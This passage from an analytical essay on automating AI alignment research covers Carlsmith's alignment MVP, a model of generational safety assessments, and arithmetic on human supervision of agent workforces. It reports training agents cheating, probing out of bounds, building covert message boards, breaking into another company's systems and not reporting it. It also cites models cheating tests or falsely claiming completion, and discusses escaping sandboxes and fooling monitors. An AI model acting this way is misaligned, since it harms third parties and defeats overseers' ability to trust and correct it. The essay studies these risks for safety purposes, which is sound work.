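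Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access it and copied it. The agent received a positive reward, which made similar cheating more likely in future. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. Its models also learn to work in teams through an official messaging tool, and OpenAI believes they generalised from this to using improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

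These findings fit Ngo's conclusion about training better than they fit Samin's about groups. They don't weaken the optimistic essay's central argument, which is about a collective of AIs that are decent to begin with. A cleaner experiment would give the same impossible tasks to agents running the same well-behaved model, let half of them communicate, and compare how often each half attacked outside systems. It would need many groups, because a single persuasive message can change what hundreds of agents do.

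Even without a clean comparison, the case is evidence against assuming that a small fault in one copy will remain small across a group. A lone agent's break-in attempt failed in May. Two months later, agents with similar habits and a way to share discoveries reached another company's production systems.

OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents using an earlier message board and decided they did not need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the company replaced the software service, which erased the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents had built new boards, because deleting the messages had not changed the model's tendency to write them. The main attack took place on 11 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. A team that reviewed its agents' work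 once a week could have missed the attack until it was over.

### Copies are not colleagues

Seven hundred human employees would differ in upbringing, loyalties and fear of prison. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a crime like this, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in a thousand. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting people and found between three and six, none of which did. The comparison is slightly unfair, since some agents saw no way to report anything and others thought it wasn't their job. But copies with the same weights are likely to have the same reasons for not reporting.

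The imaginary scorer may be another example of a shared error. The agents took the idea from a paper about ExploitGym, and hundreds of them worked for days on the assumption that it was true. Shared weights may not fully explain this, because human readers might have misunderstood the same paper, and the agents also repeated the claim to newcomers. The group did correct itself on other questions. One agent confidently predicted when the next wave of system resets would come, and others quickly pointed out when it didn't. The agents could check that prediction against events, but they had very little evidence about the scorer.

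The investigators ran into the same difficulty. They had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but adding reviewers of the same model would not remove this sort of error. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

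Using a different model as the reviewer should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Agents running on two different models joined this attack, and Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. (Copies that do research show a related sameness, as Anthropic found when its agents converged on the same few methods.)

Shared weights also make coordination easy. The first note on the main board was a few cryptic words about a technical problem, yet other agents understood such notes at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. The investigators often couldn't interpret messages without a lot of surrounding context, even though the agents wrote in something close to English. This case counts against Ngo's hope that a group would be easier to read than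 a single mind.

A developer can study and correct copies much more easily than human staff, because the copies are all one model. The investigators could read the private reasoning of more than a thousand participants, which no inquiry into human wrongdoing can do. OpenAI could also act on every copy at once. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found one more version still running. In a later test, giving a model the instructions and software that customers use cut its tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The reduction might be smaller for agents under pressure from hundreds of peers.

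This advantage has a drawback for a workforce of AI alignment researchers. A laboratory that catches one copy falsifying results has reason to suspect all the others, along with any research they have reviewed for one another. It may have to stop the whole workforce while it looks for the fault, whereas it could suspend one human researcher and keep the others at work. OpenAI now plans more training and testing for agents that interact, including practice at resisting messages from unverified channels. Retraining can be applied to every copy, but the developer will have to let the copies talk to one another again to find out whether it worked.

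## Aligning each generation with the last

OpenAI's Superalignment plan detailed only the first automated researcher. Later writers have looked more closely at the chain that would follow, in which each generation of AI researchers helps to align a more capable one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how this chain could begin and how it could fail.

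### Carlsmith's alignment MVP

Carlsmith borrows Leike's idea of a minimum viable product. Carlsmith's "alignment MVP" is AI labour that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is a higher standard than OpenAI's "roughly human-level". It concerns the quality of the work, though Carlsmith assumes that the AI would also be faster than people and easier to copy.

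He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could build an alignment MVP first and continue with its help. The MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an MVP. So if people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also do it with an MVP, and probably sooner. The MVP route might also work in cases where people alone would fail.

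In a footnote, Carlsmith says this last hope makes most sense if the MVP is somewhat better than the best people. If it is merely more efficient, it provides "only a speed-up". A speed-up could still decide the outcome, because if superintelligence arrives in five years, human researchers won't have time to solve a problem that would take them 300.

Carlsmith thinks success depends on evaluation, scheming and resources. Evaluation matters because developers who can't recognise good research can't reliably get it from an AI. They can judge the work itself or the process that produced it, and usually do both. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, a laboratory that accepts a colleague's paper relies partly on knowing that the colleague is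 trying to do good research. It has less evidence that an AI is trying to do so, and therefore has to examine the AI's paper more closely.

Research is easiest to judge when success means raising a number, like the scores that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge, but new experiments can test an interpretation, and fields like physics have a good record of settling disputes. Carlsmith worries most about "conceptual" research, where people can only think and argue. In alignment, this includes work on threat models, the nature of agency and overall safety strategies.

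He would automate the empirical research first and use much of it to learn how to evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could exclude recent string theory results from an AI's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reproduce those results with the AI's help. A method that works there might also help people judge alignment research they couldn't assess alone.

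Scheming would make all of this harder. Carlsmith hopes that the first capable AI researchers won't scheme, or that developers will be able to detect and prevent it. Otherwise developers would have to get honest work out of scheming AIs, which he finds frightening. The good record of physics is less reassuring here because physicists have rarely had to deal with sabotage. He asks whether Einstein, or a team of Einsteins, could have misled other physicists. He leaves the question open, though he thinks experiments and mathematics would limit what they could get away with. The team is more worrying, even though none of its members is cleverer than Einstein, because they could confirm one another's false results.

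Resources include data, staff, computing power and, above all, time. A developer might get its MVP too late, or have one and not run enough of it. So although Carlsmith defines the MVP by its quality, the plan needs a large quantity of its work to succeed.

### Agent N and Agent N+1

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have turned the chain into a simple model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. At every stage, many instances of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. They then produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates

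P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2. Agents do a larger share of the research at each stage. The chain has to start with an Agent 0 that isn't scheming.

According to a footnote, if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also include an estimate of whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A step can therefore fail even if Agent N+1 is perfectly honest.

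Bowkis and colleagues study the danger that an assessment could be convincing but wrong even though none of the agents that worked on it meant to deceive anyone. They set aside two obvious dangers, that a scheming agent might sabotage the research and that the researchers might not find a way to align the next agent, in which case they would at least know they had failed.

They expect such errors to come from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, whereas judging what an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model implies about Agent N+1 is much harder to supervise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea.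 Alignment researchers can't rely on such a correction, because they might discover their mistake only after deploying a misaligned AI.

Human researchers make errors of judgment too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in research by AI agents will be harder to find, and three of them would apply even if there were only one copy. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would tip off the model being tested. And people might not be able to follow an agent's argument about superintelligence.

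The other two reasons are that copies tend to share errors and that they produce a great deal of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, the chance of scheming is still about 2%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident, even if every paper reported its experiments correctly.

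Current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, and nobody has yet measured whether AI-written safety assessments contain more hidden errors than human ones. As a start, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them with the help of agents.

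### A step that is both small and large

Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that if the capability gap stays small at each stage, Agent N should be able to do the research needed to align Agent N+1. This is reasonable, because a method that worked on one model will probably need fewer changes for a similar model than for a very different one, and Agent N should be able to understand most of what a slightly better successor does.

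The model ranks agents by capability, however, without specifying whether speed and the number of copies count. Suppose each copy of Agent N+1 is slightly better than a copy of Agent N and five times faster, and there are ten times as many copies. In the table, speed means how many years of human research one copy does in a calendar year. The last row uses McAleese's guess that a person needs one hour to read and evaluate 100 hours of work.

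| | Agent N | Agent N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard research problems that one copy solves | 50% | 55% |
| Speed of each copy | 10 | 50 |
| Copies | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Researcher-years of work per year | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Effective labour if λ is 0.5 | 1,000 | about 15,800 |
| Share of the work that 1,000 people could read | All of it | 2% |

One copy of Agent N+1 is barely better than one copy of Agent N, but the new workforce does 50 times as much work, or about 16 times as much after allowing for duplication and waiting. A developer could achieve this without a scientific breakthrough, by training a slightly better model that costs much less to run and then opening another data centre.

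Reliability that was good enough for Agent N may be dangerous at this scale. Suppose Agent N causes one serious incident for every 10,000 researcher-years of work, which comes to ten incidents a year. If Agent N+1 is equally reliable, it will cause 500 a year. To keep the number at ten, the developer has to make each researcher-year 50 times safer, even though each copy is only a little more capable.

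Each generation of agents could still keep up with the next. If one hour of reading covers 100 hours of work, Agent N would need half of its working time to read everything Agent N+1 wrote. If Agent N+2 were again five times faster and ten times more numerous, Agent N+1 could review its work in the same share of its time. Human readers would fall behind much sooner, since a thousand people who could read everything by Agent N could read only 2% of the work by Agent N+1 and 0.04% of the work by Agent N+2. If the quality of the work rose only slightly with each generation, AI supervision could therefore continue for many generations, even though human supervision would almost disappear after two.

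A developer can control the quantity of labour separately from its quality. Starting with 2,000 copies of Agent N+1 would provide the same 100,000 researcher-years of work as all 10,000 copies of Agent N. At λ = 0.5, 400 copies would match Agent N's effective labour, because fast copies lose less to duplication. The developer could study the new model at that scale and add copies as the evidence improved. If something went wrong, the developer could better tell whether the new model or the larger workforce was the cause. But it would have to leave most of its new chips idle or use them for something else, which competitors might not do.

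Smaller steps also mean more steps. If each of 20 safety assessments has an independent 2% chance of being disastrously wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. Five larger steps with a 5% risk each would carry a total risk of 23%. Taking smaller steps reduces the total risk only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises.

### Checking the work

To defend a step in the chain, a developer would want to claim that people can check the work, that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that it can align the next generation, and that enough research will get done in time. These claims don't all depend on the same measure.

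Whether people can check the work depends on both per-instance quality and aggregate output. A person has to be able to understand one paper, and the whole staff has to get through enough of the papers. Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated the size of the second problem. He supposed that 10,000 agents run all day and each write 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 10^12 tokens per day

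He compared this with 1,000 people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 6 × 10^8 words per week, or about 10^8 per day

The agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but this hardly affects the comparison. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing power has been growing, Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million by 2030.

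This comparison makes supervision look harder than it is. By the same arithmetic, a single agent writes as much as 1,000 people can read, yet nobody needs 1,000 people to supervise one agent. Even at the 50 tokens a second that Finnveden assumed, one agent would write as much as 50 people can read.

Lermen also writes that Anthropic was already running thousands of alignment research agents in parallel, citing the weak-to-strong study. In that study, Wen and colleagues ran teams of nine agents, and mentioned thousands only as something a developer could do in principle. Lermen rightly notes that his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though the experiment is still a useful test of it. At his rate, nine agents would need 9,000 readers, but a small group of researchers supervised them without reading everything and caught several attempts to cheat.

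On the mathematics problems, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On a programming task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked, instead of getting the strong model to judge it. Anthropic disqualified these entries and concluded that people must inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Limiting how often agents could submit answers hardly helped. The cheating stopped only at extreme limits, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Nobody knows how many tricks the researchers missed, but they found these with far fewer than 9,000 readers.

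One reason is that, as Leike argued, checking a result can take much less work than discovering it. Carlsmith gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes may take an enormous search, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, even if the source was dishonest. If an alignment result came with a check like that, a million copies could work on it and one person could verify it. A formal proof comes close, although people still have to decide whether the theorem captures what they care about.

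Reviewers also don't need to read every token, since most of what an agent writes is plans, drafts, code and failed attempts. Finnveden guessed that 100 tokens contribute as much to research as one second of a person's time, so Lermen's 10,000 agents would do the work of about 420,000 full-time researchers. If one hour of reading covers 100 hours of research, about 4,200 people could evaluate all the finished papers. Lermen's thousand readers would then be too few by a factor of about four instead of 10,000. Both rates are guesses, and if 100 hours of research took ten hours to evaluate, 42,000 people would be needed.

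Reading the finished papers tests the research but not the agents' conduct. An agent might break into another company's computers and still hand in a good paper. To catch this, the developer has to monitor the agents while they work, and only software can monitor that much activity. Lermen says the software would have to condense the record about ten-thousandfold before a person reads it. The developer would need a reliable AI overseer for this, and building one is itself a goal of alignment research. Lermen also expects people to stop double-checking once the first few rounds turn out fine, as they do with other kinds of automation.

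Summaries of the research raise a similar problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that if an agent selects the most important papers, reviewers have less to combine but must trust the agent's selection. They suggest that an agent could instead condense many papers into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. Its accuracy would measure how much information the new studies had kept. This is a sensible way to test a summary, but a summary that passes would still repeat any mistakes in the original conclusions.

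### Catastrophe, reach and time

Showing that a system can't cause a catastrophe requires limiting the total output of its copies, or at least testing all the copies together. Suppose that the agents' secure environment has a flaw that would take one skilled person 1,000 years to find. One copy of Agent N+1 would need 20 years. At λ = 0.5, all the copies of Agent N working together would need a year, and all the copies of Agent N+1 would need about three weeks. If Agent N failed to escape in six months of testing, that would be almost no evidence about whether Agent N+1 could escape, even though a single copy of Agent N+1 is hardly any better at finding flaws than a single copy of Agent N.

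Per-instance quality matters more when a catastrophe would require an idea that no copy is capable of having. Even then, a developer has to be confident that no easier route exists. (For the same reason, a company threshold that describes one worker's job can't support this claim unless the company also limits the number of workers.)

Whether the next step is achievable depends first on the quality of Agent N. Carlsmith accepts that research at the level of top human experts might not be enough to align a superintelligence, however much of it is done, even with a series of intermediate systems. In that case more copies wouldn't help, and people would have to give up on superintelligence or find better researchers, perhaps by emulating human brains. But if the step needs only many ordinary experiments, the copies' combined output can make up for a lack of brilliant ideas.

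This claim is strongest when each instance of the new generation is only slightly better than an instance of the old one, because the older mind is then more likely to come up with the idea that makes the newer one safe. But in the worked example, the researchers also have to understand how 100,000 fast copies behave together, and they may not be able to learn that from experiments on 10,000 slower ones.

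The claim that enough research will get done in time is almost entirely about aggregate output. Suppose that aligning Agent N+1 takes 500 years of effective labour, and Agent N supplies 1,000 years of it per calendar year. The research would then take six months. If other copies of Agent N can help build Agent N+1 in three months, the alignment research will be late. Doubling the number of copies would shorten the research only to about four months at λ = 0.5, while doubling their speed would shorten it to three.

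Lermen expects capabilities research to gain more from automation than alignment research does, because capabilities results are easier to score. Carlsmith shares some of this concern. He stresses that extra time would be extremely valuable even to a developer with a working alignment MVP, and that trying to do alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.

The developer can't solve the problem of time just by running more agents, because adding agents makes the claims about checking and catastrophe harder to defend.

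### A long human-level stage

The plan looks more promising if AI researchers remain near human quality for several years. The history of games suggests that machines can take years to go from matching humans to far surpassing them, though some people expect machines to be far better as soon as they can do a task at all. According to one participant in an online debate, chess programs were comparable with human players in the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become vastly better. Go programs took about eight years to make similar progress.

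If alignment research followed the same pattern, developers would have time to study real systems with about human ability. They could see when serious misalignment appears, try to correct it, and use the systems for research or for jobs that they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. Another participant thought there was about a 60% chance that AIs wouldn't scheme until some time after they had surpassed the top human experts at nearly everything. The same participant gave a roughly 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also successfully hand over alignment research.

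A sceptic in the same debate compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. Years of experience with a baby dragon may not prepare anyone for the day it can burn the city down. The others could answer that the experience is better than none, and that people would have human-level AI to help them prepare.

Carlsmith also expects a useful stage, but for a different reason. He thinks an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, because it would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for itself if it wanted to build successors that shared its goals. So somebody will probably have an AI that could serve as an alignment MVP before anyone loses control. But the AI might not do the work honestly, and the stage might not last long enough.

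Its length also depends on the measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projected that the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. If that continued for three years with no improvement in quality, the workforce would grow more than 15,000-fold, but its effective labour would grow only 125-fold at λ = 0.5. Developers would get the most research in the later years, when people could supervise the smallest share of it.

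### When people leave the chain

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) doubts that people can hand over alignment research completely. He published the essay in November 2026, when AI companies had begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He supports using AI to help with alignment research, but writes that fully automating it "seems a contradiction in terms". If people build an AI to do all later alignment research, building that AI is their last piece of alignment work. They have to get it right, and nobody outside the system can correct their mistakes afterwards.

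He argues more exactly in a footnote that once people have started the process and stepped away, the initial system, including its alignment researchers, is either aligned with humanity or not. He allows a possible exception if the system could simulate people faithfully enough to keep getting human input. But a less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of human beings, the kind of model developers would already have tried to build into an aligned AI.

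Conitzer also doubts that people know what they would be preparing for. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions included fixing security flaws, understanding in depth how to align advanced AI, and making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had quite different futures in mind, which might range from a more powerful version of today's AI to an AI whose way of thinking people couldn't follow at all. In the latter case, asking people for guidance might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

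The argument is strong against a complete handover, but it doesn't rule out every version of the plan. Carlsmith's alignment MVP, for example, doesn't require a complete handover. People could evaluate automated research as it appears and intervene when they find a problem. Bowkis and colleagues, however, describe a plan that ends with people handing over primary responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

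Even in a complete handover, the last piece of human work may be easier than the whole problem. People would need to create a system that continues the research honestly and competently, but they wouldn't need to know what it will discover. A government that founds a research institute is in a similar position, except that it can later close the institute or replace its director. Conitzer notes in a footnote that people would have to get the combined system right, not just one copy.

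Conitzer thinks that the process of aligning each generation may be too fast, or the decisions too complex, for people to contribute much, even if the AI tries to help them. He wonders whether judges deciding on bail will ever go against an opaque AI system that has labelled someone "high-risk". People would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman AI about the safety of its successor.

Speed adds to the pressure on careful developers to shorten human review of safety assessments, just as the assessments become harder to understand. Suppose that agents need one week to prepare each assessment and build the next generation, and that people need four weeks to review the assessment. A developer that waits for the review completes one generation every five weeks, while a competitor that skips it completes five in the same time.
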